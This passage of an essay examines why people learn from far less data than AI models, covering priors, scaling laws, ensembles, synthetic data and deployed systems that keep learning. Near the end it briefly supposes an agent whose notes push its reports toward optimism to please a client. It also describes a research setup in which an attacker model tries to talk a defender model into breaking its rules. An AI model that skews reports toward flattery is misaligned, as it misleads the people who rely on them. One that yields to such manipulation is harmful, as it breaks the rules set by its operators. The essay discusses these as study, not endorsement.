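Prior knowledge clearly matters, but the cues in this experiment account for only part of the gap. Hiding cues in the small game cut people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. If hiding every visual cue slowed people elevenfold there, as it did in the full game, the program would still need about 120 times as many actions as people. Players of the hardest version also kept some useful knowledge, such as that things fall and that the left key moves the character left. The researchers could barely finish the game themselves when they also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. Prior knowledge may therefore explain some of the remaining 120-fold gap, but nobody has measured how much.

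Tsividis and colleagues (2021) tested the idea by giving a program built-in notions of objects, physics, agents and goals. It learned Atari-style games from about as much play as people need. This shows how valuable good priors are, but not how easily a neural network could acquire them, because the program wasn't a neural network trained from scratch.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game by Dubey and colleagues, 30 people went straight to a princess and missed rewards hidden elsewhere, because reaching her ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

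The experiments don't show whether people inherit these priors or learn them. Infants treat objects as connected wholes by about two months and group things by appearance at three to five months, but they don't recognize individual objects quickly until 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues point out that the cues players struggled most without are the ones infants pick up earliest. But even a two-month-old has spent several hundred hours looking at the world, and if a child learns the priors by looking, that experience should count as data.

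### What a genome can hold

If evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, it had to pass on the results through the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* allows a whole byte per letter.) Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, those would take up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times as much as the genome. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, so the genome has at most one bit for about every 17,000 synapses.

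Evolution therefore can't have given people anything like a trained frontier model. Patel suggests that evolution produced good settings for learning and good goals to learn toward, while the equivalent of training the weights happens within a lifetime. Organic chemistry and computer programming are also too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

The size argument doesn't rule out useful inborn knowledge, because the rules for growing a useful structure can be short. A few lines of code give a network the assumption that helped Dubey's program with similar-looking objects. A foal walks within hours of birth, so a genome can evidently encode some working skills. The human genome's 750 megabytes could hold three copies of the small GPT-2, although the genome also has to describe the rest of the body.

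Deaf children in Nicaragua had no common language when new schools began bringing them together in the late 1970s. Over the following years they created one with its own grammar, which showed how much of a language people can supply themselves. This could reflect an inborn tendency toward grammar or a general need to coordinate. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) found that simple programs that had to cooperate also invented a code with interpretable symbols, but it was far simpler than a human language.

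The researcher Adam Marblestone argues that evolution's most important contribution was a set of rewards. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the approval of others steer a child toward experiences worth learning from. Rewards for novelty also help machines learn games where points are rare. DeepMind's Agent57 used them to beat the usual human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari set. These rewards made the hardest games learnable, but the agent still needed billions of frames.

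The brain might also have a better way of adjusting its connections than gradient descent. Neuroscientists generally doubt that the brain uses gradient descent, but the biologically plausible alternatives that researchers have tried don't outperform it on ordinary computer chips.

### How much the senses supply

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that children learn from a large amount of data, because they see so much. In 2024 he assumed that each of the 2 million fibers in the optic nerves carries 10 bytes a second. Over the 16,000 waking hours of a four-year-old's life, that comes to about 1.15 million gigabytes, or 57 times the size of a training set of 10 trillion tokens. By age 12, the ratio would be about 170.

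The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects this estimate. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a human fiber carries about 10 bits a second, not 10 bytes. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so the essay counts the second as adding only 20%. The largest disclosed training sets have also grown to 40 trillion tokens, which hold about 160 trillion bits after adjusting for the predictability of text. With these changes, a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as such a training set holds.

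Even the corrected figure is uncertain. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites averages of 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of guinea-pig cells, but only 2 to 3 for rabbit cells that responded to flashing spots. That range alone would put the ratio anywhere from about 3 to 30. The result depends even more on where in the visual system one measures. In the table, the rate at the light-sensitive cones comes from *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, and the two lowest rates come from *The restless brain*. The other assumptions come from the essay.

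| Where the rate applies | Bits per second, one eye | Total by age 12, relative to 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cones in the retina | 1.6 billion | 2,400 times |
| Optic nerve, from guinea-pig cells | 10 million | 15 times |
| Optic nerve, lower estimate | 1 million | 1.5 times |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | 0.015 times |

LeCun has since lowered his estimate. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he now says that a four-year-old has seen about as much data as all the text on the internet, or 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. This is roughly one byte per fiber per second, close to the guinea-pig rate.

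People who lack a sense provide a better test than any of these totals. By one rough estimate, more than 99% of the information the senses send to the brain is visual. A blind 12-year-old would then have received about a seventh as much information as the training set holds, while a sighted child would have received 15 times as much. Yet blind people are just as intelligent as sighted people and have little trouble except with tasks that need sight. Patel makes the same argument about deaf people, and says those who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer words than the 200 million he assumes for others. He cites no study for this difference in words, and a child in a signing family may see a great deal of language.

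Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. She began to learn language at six, from words spelled into her hand, and later graduated from college. Her case is impressive but not decisive, because she could see and hear for her first 19 months. There is less evidence about people deafblind from birth, many of whom have other disabilities or little access to language. Access to language seems to matter more than the amount of sensory data, because deaf children who have no usable language in their early years often have lasting trouble with grammar.

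These cases show that people can become intelligent without a huge stream of visual data. But blind children still handle objects and move around, so people may still need some contact with the physical world. LeCun's argument is also stronger for skills that depend on sight. He points out that machines still lack the physical common sense of a house cat, and reading more text may be a poor way to acquire it.

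### Choosing what to learn

Children can seek out the information they lack. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes eight-month-olds who throw one toy after another from a high chair and watch each one fall. At around that age, infants are learning that unsupported objects drop, and a floating balloon fascinates them. He describes curiosity as trying actions whose results one can't yet predict.

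Choosing which questions to ask can save a lot of data. Someone who has to find a secret number between 1 and 1,000 needs at most ten well-chosen questions of the form "Is it above 500?" If the questions are drawn at random, they need about 1,500 on average. Few real problems divide so neatly, so this 150-fold saving is closer to a best case than a typical one.

Held and Hein (1963) separated the effect of acting from the effect of seeing. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for sessions in a small carousel. As one kitten walked, its movements carried the other in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Afterward, only the kittens that had walked judged depth normally and put out their paws when lowered toward a surface. Acting therefore mattered a great deal, but the carried kittens caught up after about two days of moving freely in the light.

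*Brains over Bots* (2025), an article from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, presents a theory by Caroline Rowland and colleagues that children learn language fast because they explore, use several senses at once and take part in social exchanges. The institute says a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. The theory combines findings from several fields, but the article gives no estimate of how much data any of these factors saves.

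Two findings suggest that social exchange explains only part of the gap. Tsimane' children learn to speak although adults seldom address them directly, and a small BabyLM model that received feedback on its stories improved at storytelling but at little else. Frank suggests that training on human feedback made ChatGPT respond appropriately in conversation. That feedback came after the model had been trained on hundreds of billions of words, so it is weak evidence about whether interaction could replace them.

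### Replay and imagined practice

EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer showed that programs can learn a game with less real play by practicing inside a learned model of it. The brain may do something similar. While a rat rests after running along a track, the cells that fired in sequence during the run fire again in the same order, roughly 20 times faster. When Girardeau and colleagues (2009) suppressed the bursts of activity that carry much of this replay, rats were slower to learn which arms of a maze held food.

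Even on generous assumptions about replay during sleep, plain repetition can explain only a small part of the gap. If people replayed their experiences at 20 times normal speed through eight hours of sleep every night, they would get 160 hours of replay for each 16-hour day, or ten extra passes through the day's events. BabyLM models are allowed ten passes through their 100 million words, and they still learn almost no general knowledge.

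Imagining new situations could help more, because it can produce examples that never happened. Some commentators on the essay suggest that the brain does this unconsciously and much faster than real time. Steven Byrnes finds that implausible, and there is no good measurement of how much people learn this way. Waymo and Tesla already train in learned simulators and still use far more driving data than a teenager does. According to the essay, this is because the computers in their cars are small. Tesla's current one has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each, which is thousands of times fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

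### How much size can save

Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, and the brain may be the largest network of all. The full form of the scaling law that DeepMind fitted for Chinchilla allows a calculation of how far this could go:

L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, A/N<sup>a</sup> is the error due to the model's limited size, and B/D<sup>b</sup> is the error due to limited data. If the model becomes infinitely large, the size error disappears. The data error can then grow by the same amount without changing the loss, so the model can manage with fewer tokens, D′:

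B/D′<sup>b</sup> = A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

Dividing both sides by B/D<sup>b</sup> gives the saving:

D/D′ = (1 + R)<sup>1/b</sup>, where R = (A/N<sup>a</sup>) / (B/D<sup>b</sup>).

The saving depends on R, the ratio of size error to data error. A compute-optimal model is one whose developer has divided a fixed amount of computing between parameters and tokens in the way that gives the lowest loss. The computing needed is proportional to N × D, so adding 1% to the parameters means giving up about 1% of the tokens. That swap lowers the size error by a percent and raises the data error by b percent. At the best split the two effects cancel, so a × A/N<sup>a</sup> = b × B/D<sup>b</sup>, and therefore R = b/a. The most that size can save a compute-optimal model is then

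(1 + b/a)<sup>1/b</sup>.

With Chinchilla's constants, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849, this comes to 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and found a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, which gives 7.1. Patel rounds the limit to about ten. This limit assumes an infinitely large model, but the brain is finite. Going from 5 trillion parameters to 100 trillion, one for each synapse in the brain, would cut the data needed by a factor of only about four.

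The saving is much larger for a small model trained on a lot of data. For 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, as in the smallest Llama 3.1, Besiroglu and colleagues' constants (A = 482 and B = 2,085) give a size error of 0.173 and a data error of 0.0316. R is then 5.49, and the saving is 6.49<sup>2.73</sup>, or about 166-fold. More data would barely improve the small model, so a bigger one could match it with far less. A model with 100 trillion parameters would already give a saving of about 150-fold.

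Even the infinitely large model would need 90 billion tokens, or about 70 billion words, to match the small Llama. That is about 170 times as much language as a well-read 20-year-old has encountered. Size could account for about half of the gap between the small Llama and people on a logarithmic scale, but it would account for much less of the gap for a compute-optimal frontier model.

These results depend on constants that researchers don't know precisely. The table includes a refit of the Chinchilla data, taken from *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026).

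| Source of the constants | a | b | Saving, compute-optimal model | Saving, 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, rounded as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 | 55 |
| Chinchilla, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 | 78 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 | 166 |
| The same, with five unusual runs included | 0.345 | 0.452 | 6.4 | 332 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.3511 | 0.4587 | 6.2 | 333 |

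The limit for compute-optimal models hardly changes, but the figure for the small model varies sixfold. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants are probably better than the original ones, because DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. Still, their estimate of B has a standard error of 1,293, more than half the estimate itself. The training runs used at most about 500 billion tokens, so applying the formula to 15 trillion means extrapolating to about 30 times as many tokens as the largest run used.

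Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show how unreliable such extrapolation can be. For four sets of training runs, including the one from Besiroglu and colleagues, they looked for other curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest run's computing, the estimates of how much computing a given loss would take differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Imperfect fitting caused part of that spread, but on artificial data, even two nearly perfect fits differed 75-fold.

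The formula is least reliable for learners like the brain, with many connections and little data. A 13-year-old who has heard 133 million tokens has had about one token for every 750,000 synapses. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out of their main fit had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their loss was much higher than the formula could explain. The formula also implies that an infinitely large model trained on 133 million tokens would do no better than a 35-million-parameter model trained on about 950 million. The 13-year-old has obviously learned more about the world than such a model. But people are poor at predicting the next token, so loss isn't a good measure of what they know.

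A synapse may also hold less information than a model parameter. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information. That would fit in 12.5 gigabytes, less than the small Llama takes up at 16 bits per parameter. Others assume about 5 bits per synapse, which gives an upper bound 5,000 times higher. If Byrnes is right, the brain doesn't have more storage than the small Llama, so its size explains very little of why people need less data.

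### What the disagreement is about

Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve from today's models. The formula partly supports him, because it implies that enlarging a compute-optimal model can't close a gap of a factor of thousands or more. But a scaling law describes one combination of network design, text and training method, and any improvement in these also puts models on a different curve. His argument therefore doesn't settle whether closing the gap would take a deep discovery or a series of ordinary improvements.

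*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* takes the second view. It argues that most of the gap comes from comparing educated people with untrained networks, children who see and hear with models that only read, and large brains with small models. It also argues that known methods such as learned simulators, replay and synthetic data would close most of the rest, though they usually need more computing. This explanation is convincing for driving, where a teenager's earlier experience is clearly relevant. It is less convincing for language, because blind children learn language well without most of the extra sensory data, and nobody has combined the known methods into a system that learns as much as a child from a child's experience.

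Byrnes thinks the brain uses a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. He expects that, once someone finds it, a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. According to the essay, that estimate is too low by a factor of at least 1,000. Byrnes replies that it rests mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does, and only secondarily on sample efficiency. He also agrees that comparing a teenager's driving lessons with all of Waymo's data is unfair, but says no existing program could pass the fairer test he proposed, which allows 30 hours in a car after 18 years of virtual experience. The brain proves that efficient learning is possible, but it doesn't show how much computing a chip would need to do the same.

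Frank's view that several causes work together fits the evidence best, since none of them seems sufficient alone. It is also the hardest to refute, because he doesn't say how much each cause contributes.

An experiment could separate these views by giving people and a program such as EfficientZero V2 the same game, with every cue hidden, gravity altered and the keys scrambled. If people then needed almost as many actions as the program to learn it, prior knowledge would explain most of their advantage in games. If they still needed only a hundredth as many, the case that people have a better learning algorithm would be much stronger.

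For language, researchers could train a large network only on a nearly complete recording of one childhood, such as those that Raviv and colleagues are collecting. A network that learned to talk like a three-year-old would show that existing methods and a child's experience are enough. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the network couldn't act or ask questions, so researchers could next let it do both in a virtual home. Adding built-in notions of objects and agents would then help show whether the network had lacked the right prior or the right algorithm. Researchers could also train ever larger networks on the same 100 million words, tuning the training method for each size, to test whether the benefit of size levels off where the formula predicts.

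The essayist gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, perhaps with some standard additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about 17,500 hours (two years) of varied driving. That is far less than Waymo has used but almost 600 times the 30 hours in Byrnes's challenge. A success would therefore support the essay's view that known methods can go much further, but it wouldn't meet Byrnes's challenge unless the program could learn most of what it needed before it started driving.

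## How machine sample efficiency is being raised, and at what cost

Developers had little reason to use text efficiently when they could download more. But each year the supply of web text grows by about 3%, while the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold, according to estimates that Kim and colleagues cite. At those rates, five years would bring 16% more text and about 1,000 times as much computing. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to use more computing to learn more from the same text.

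### Repeating the data

The simplest way is to train on the text again. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text. Their formula converts U unique tokens and R extra passes into an equivalent amount of fresh data:

D′ = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

The constant R*, fitted at about 15, controls how quickly repeats lose their value. Four passes include three repeats, so D′ is about 3.7U. No number of passes can bring D′ above about 16U.

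This formula can't describe a model that gets worse with more passes, and Muennighoff and colleagues left most such runs out of their fit. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/(U × (1 + R))<sup>b</sup> + P × R × N/U

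The third term counts repeated data as if it were fresh, and the last term is a penalty that reduces that benefit. The penalty grows with the number of parameters N and shrinks with the amount of unique text, because a large model can more easily memorize a small collection. Lovelace and colleagues also fitted a fuller version, with exponents added to the penalty. To test it, they used it and two earlier formulas to choose models for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget, then trained those models. The table gives their perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

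| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, fuller version | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

After a few passes over the same text, extra computing is better used to train a larger model than to repeat the text again. Bryant (2026) calculates in *Practical Scaling Laws* that as data become more expensive, the best choice shifts toward smaller datasets and more passes.

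### Regularization and ensembles

Training can also discourage memorization directly. A common method is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so that only patterns the data keep reinforcing remain. Raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength cut the penalty Lovelace and colleagues measured by about 70%.

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens and found that the best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual setting. At the usual setting, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With strong weight decay, every increase in size helped, and the largest model did as well as the standard method would with 2.09 times the data.

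Kim and colleagues then trained an ensemble, a group of models that each learn from the same text but start from a different random state, and averaged the models' predictions. This may help because each model picks up different patterns in the text. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched the standard method trained on 3.75 times as much data. The 5.17-fold data saving reported for the best recipe is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

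The 17.5-fold data saving in mathematics was measured on real models, but the comparison favored the smaller dataset. Eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained further on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. One copy trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. But the single copy kept the original training settings, while better settings and repetition accounted for about half of the improvement at 4 billion tokens. Tuning the run on the full collection would probably have reduced the measured saving.

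An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Distillation can avoid most of that extra compute by training one model to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight write new text, then trained a single small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Even when the new text came from a single model of the same size, a model trained partly on it beat the model that wrote it. Training on model-written text alone, however, can make models worse.

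### Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a contest to reach the lowest loss after training on 100 million tokens of web text. One track has almost no limit on compute, and others allow 15 minutes to two hours on a machine with eight H100 processors.

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) provides a reference curve for expressing the results as data savings. The curve gives the loss of an ordinary small model at each amount of data from 100 million to 2 billion tokens. An entry that matches the ordinary model's loss at 1 billion tokens is ten times as data-efficient. The table applies this curve to some of the records in the unlimited track. The costs assume the price Q Labs gives for the first entry, about $12 for 47 minutes on eight processors.

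| Date (2026) | Main change | Loss | Data efficiency | Processor hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 26 | One large model with strong weight decay | 3.402 | 3.9 times | 6 | $12 |
| February 27 | Eight models averaged | 3.264 | 5.2 times | 54 | $100 |
| March 7 | Each model also imitates the one before | 3.126 | 8.0 times | 130 | $250 |
| March 19 | Larger models that reuse some layers | 3.045 | 10.1 times | 700 | $1,350 |
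| April 23 | More models and better training methods | 3.001 | 12.1 times | 2,200 | $4,200 |

Between the first and last rows, data efficiency tripled while the computing rose about 350-fold.

Mandal and colleagues, several of whom work at Q Labs, then found a way to produce many models with less compute. Their method, q0, raises and lowers the learning rate (the size of each training step) in cycles of two passes through the text, and saves a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. The next cycle starts with large steps, which push the model toward a different solution. After a short warm-up, each new copy also learns to imitate the probabilities that the previous copy gave to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the correct token alone, for instance that "sofa" would have been a better guess than "Tuesday".

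Finally, q0 uses a small amount of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the average. When Mandal and colleagues limited the ensemble to eight copies, only two of those chosen were among the eight best individually. The others had higher losses but corrected mistakes that the best ones shared.

After 256 passes, q0 reached a data efficiency of 12, compared with 10 for eight separately trained models given the same number of passes. It matched those eight models after only about 56 passes, a 4.6-fold saving. Each pass took more computation, however, so the saving in computation was probably closer to 2.5-fold. Increasing the passes from 256 to 960 raised q0's data efficiency only to 12.9.

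These multipliers depend heavily on the reference curve. The first Slowrun entry, a single well-regularized model, was already 3.9 times as data-efficient as the ordinary one, so part of the 12.9 comes from correcting training settings that suit plentiful data. On three tests of science and everyday knowledge, Mandal and colleagues estimated the largest version's data efficiency at 16, but its average score was only 1.6 percentage points above that of the eight separate models. Each test has a standard error of about one point, so the 16 is very uncertain.

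### What a saved token costs

One way to judge whether such a saving is worth its price is to calculate the cost per token saved. An ordinary model would have needed about 1.2 billion tokens to reach the same loss as the April record, so the $4,200 of computing replaced 1.1 billion tokens, at about $3.80 per million.

Spending more on computing to save data is a bad deal for web text, which costs almost nothing to copy, but a very good one for text that experts write to order. If an expert writes 500 words an hour and earns $100 an hour, a million tokens cost about $150,000. A model 1,000 times larger would need roughly 1,000 times as much computing per token, so saving a million tokens would cost $3,800, still a small fraction of what the expert would be paid to write them. This assumes that the methods work as well on large models and expert text as they do in the contest, which nobody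 has shown.

Over its 256 passes, q0 processes 25.6 billion tokens, about 21 times the 1.2 billion fresh tokens that would give the same loss. It also runs 10 of its 30 layers five times for each token and computes the earlier copy's predictions. Altogether, it uses roughly 60 times as much computing as a model of the same size trained once on those fresh tokens.

The best q0 ensemble also takes a lot of computing to run. It has 128 members, so each token takes 128 times the computing of a single member. An ensemble of 16 does almost as well. Mandal and colleagues suggest distilling the ensemble into one model but didn't try it.

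### Text that the model writes itself

A model can also get more from a collection of documents by learning how they relate to each other. Ordinary pretraining treats a scientific paper and the program that implements it as two unrelated texts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, find pairs of similar documents and train a model to write the second when given the first. They then use this model to write new documents based on the originals. In one example, it was given a review of San Diego coffeehouses and wrote an essay about espresso machines. Finally, they train a new model on both the real and the synthetic text.

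In the main experiment, all the models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens, counting repeats. One model trained on 10 billion real tokens repeated 20 times and averaged 47.7% on six question-answering tests. Another trained on the same 10 billion tokens plus 75 billion synthetic ones and scored 2.3 points higher. A third trained on 200 billion different real tokens and scored 5.5 points higher than the first. Adding synthetic text therefore gave 42% of the improvement that came from using 20 times as much real text. In a run five times larger, the figure was 48%, but the comparison model there had only about ten times as much real text. A later version of the study, which also trained 6-billion-parameter models, reports up to about 60%.

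These percentages are shares of the benefit of having 20 times the data, not of the data itself. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of text, 42% of that benefit is what you would get from about 3.5 times the data (20<sup>0.42</sup>), and 60% is what you would get from about 6 times.

An automated check found factual mistakes in 15% of the synthetic documents in the smaller run and 9% in the larger one, compared with 2% of real documents. The method also relied on more than the 10 billion tokens, because the model that matched similar documents had been trained on other text. The equal training budgets don't include the computing used to write the synthetic documents. Producing a token takes about a third as much computing as training on it, so producing 75 billion would add at least 12% to the budget, not counting the search for similar documents or the training of the model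 that wrote the synthetic ones.

### Training on patterns first

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han et al., 2026) describes a method that saves both data and computing. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together, each according to the state of its neighbors. Lee and colleagues used grids of 12 by 12 cells, each with ten possible states. For every sequence of grids, they generated a new random rule in the form of a tiny neural network, and they discarded sequences that were too simple. The language model had to predict how each grid would develop, which required working out the hidden rule from the earlier grids. It trained on 164 million tokens of these sequences before moving on to ordinary text.

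The models that had trained on grids reached the text-only models' final loss 1.3 to 1.6 times faster and ended with 4% to 6% lower perplexity. On educational web text, the speedup grew from 1.3 times for a model with 1.6 billion parameters to 1.6 times for one with 3 billion. For the larger model, the grids added less than 0.2% to the 98 billion tokens of text it trained on. Training first on grids even helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of real text.

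Most of the benefit was in the attention layers. The grids seem to give the model a useful tendency to look for rules in what it has just read. The effect on skills was mixed. The share of school mathematics problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%, and the gain on one programming test wasn't statistically significant. Code benefited from simpler patterns than web text did, so developers may have to adjust the grids to suit the text used in later training.

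### Learning more from each attempt

Reinforcement learning is often limited by attempts at a task rather than by text. GRPO gives the model no training signal when every attempt in a group fails, but self-distillation can. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) show the model its failed attempt together with feedback, such as an error message from a program. The feedback changes the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of that attempt, and training moves the model toward those new probabilities even without the feedback. The model gets a correction for every token instead of one grade for thousands of them. On hard problems, this method found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

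Another approach is to store successful attempts and mix them into later groups. If 15 new attempts all fail, adding one stored success brings the average reward to 1/16 and gives the success an advantage of about 3.9. *RLEP* (Zhang et al., 2025) used such replay and reached the ordinary method's best accuracy with fewer updates. Old attempts become less useful as the model changes, much as EfficientZero V2's early recordings did.

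Both methods reduce the number of attempts but use more computing on each. Replaying successes also requires the model to have succeeded at least once, and self-distillation works only if the model can understand the feedback.

### How fast sample efficiency is rising

The best-known estimates of algorithmic progress measure compute efficiency, or how much less computing a model needs to reach the same performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this improves about sixfold a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Neither claim shows how quickly models' need for data is falling.

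Compute efficiency and sample efficiency can move in opposite directions. Chinchilla used compute more efficiently than earlier models by being smaller and training on more text, while q0 saves data by using far more compute. The cellular automata improve both kinds of efficiency.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much in recent years. He thinks models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. His evidence is that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that competitors can copy data by querying a public model but can't copy training tricks that way, so the open models' quick progress suggests that data matter most.

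This is reasonable evidence that data matter, but competitors can also learn about training methods from published papers and people who change jobs. Patel also counts reinforcement learning as a way of making data, since it uses computing to find good answers for the model to learn from. By that definition, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining is "more data" too, even though it starts from the same collection. To separate the effect of data from the effect of methods, researchers have to keep the original data the same and change only the method.

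Such experiments show progress. In BabyLM, GPT-BERT scored higher on grammar after training on 10 million words than GPT-2 did after 100 million. In Slowrun's one-hour track, the loss fell from 3.402 to 3.195 between February 26 and April 26, 2026. On the reference curve, that is a rise in data efficiency from 3.9 to 6.1, and training time increased by only about a quarter. Roughly 40% of the unlimited track's improvement over much the same period, measured on a logarithmic scale, was therefore achievable with little extra computation.

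These results don't refute Patel's account of the leading models, whose developers could get plenty of fresh text and had little need for such methods, but they do show that the methods can be improved. Kim and colleagues' data savings held at every size they tested, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. But the curves for their old and new methods fell at nearly the same rate as data increased. A model trained with the new methods needs several times less text to reach the same performance, but it doesn't learn any faster as it goes, so it still lacks the accelerating returns that Frank found in children.

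On the one-hour track, data efficiency rose from 3.9 to 5.4 in the first three weeks, but only to 6.1 in the next five and a half. New contests usually start with the easy gains, so the 16-fold improvement implied by continuing the track's average pace for a year would be a poor forecast.

A trustworthy trend line for machine sample efficiency would need the same training text and the same performance target every year, with compute either fixed or reported alongside the result. It would have to count any data used to train helper models, such as those that write or select text. The tests should be hidden from the people tuning the methods. The comparison should also be repeated at several dataset sizes, because a method that helps with 100 million tokens may do nothing with 10 trillion. Old methods would need careful retuning, or the new ones would look better than they are.

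No published trend line meets these conditions. BabyLM has kept the same word limits since 2023, but entrants choose their own text, and the organizers changed the rules on rereading in 2025. Slowrun keeps the text fixed, but it has only a few months of records at a single amount of data, and entrants can see the loss they are trying to lower. TasteVal reports a three-month doubling in how well models use computing time for experiments, not in sample efficiency. The multipliers of 3.75 from Kim and colleagues in 2025 and 12.9 from q0 in 2026 can't be joined into a trend, because the first is relative to a carefully tuned method and the second to an ordinary small model.

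A large developer could produce a better estimate by training small versions of its models from each of the past five years on one fixed collection of text, then plotting how much text each model needed to reach the same loss.

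## How deployed systems learn, and what faster learning would change

Many AI products already learn after release, mostly by keeping notes. A few change their weights in response to users, which so far takes a great many interactions. Better sample efficiency would let these products learn both good and bad lessons from fewer interactions.

### Three levels of learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a deployed system by its state z, which covers everything it retains: the conversation so far, any stored notes and the weights. The system's answer y to a question x is a random draw from the distribution p(y | z, x). In a frozen system, z never changes. They distinguish three levels of learning according to which part of z changes.

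| | Within a session | Stored notes | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The text the model is working from | Files or a database outside the model | The model itself |
| How long it lasts | Until the session ends | Until someone deletes or overwrites the note | Until further training changes it |
| Who can read it | The user and the developer, except for any hidden reasoning | Anyone with access, if the notes are plain text | Nobody directly |
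| Who shares it | Normally one user | One user, a team or many copies of an agent | One user or all users |

ChatGPT and Claude can both carry information from one conversation to the next. If a user mentions a nut allergy in March, the chatbot can leave nuts out of a recipe it suggests in June. Coding agents rely more heavily on written notes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads standing instructions for a project from a file called CLAUDE.md, which several agents working on the same task can share. Skill files hold instructions for one kind of job, and the agent loads them when it needs them.

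An agent that keeps notes can already learn something lasting from a single correction if the lesson fits in a sentence or two, such as which command runs the tests. But the agent has to find the note and follow it, and some skills are hard to write down. Notes can also reinforce themselves, because they influence what the agent retrieves and writes later. If an agent notes that a client likes optimistic forecasts, its next reports will be more optimistic, and the client's polite thanks may seem to confirm the note.

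### Weights that change in use

The code editor Cursor offers a model called Composer, which the company retrains on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the weights, tests the result and releases it. In a trial on real users, retraining raised the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

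Each cycle uses billions of tokens because the signal from users is noisy. If an interaction averages 50,000 tokens, two billion tokens cover 40,000 interactions. Composer is a borderline case of the third level. Its weights change several times a day in response to users, but only after the company runs its tests, and Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count new versions that a developer releases.

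A research system needs far less data. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", tested a model with 8 billion parameters, the defender, that had to obey several rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. The defender had one attempt at each of 100 scenarios, while a second processor updated a small set of weights added to it.

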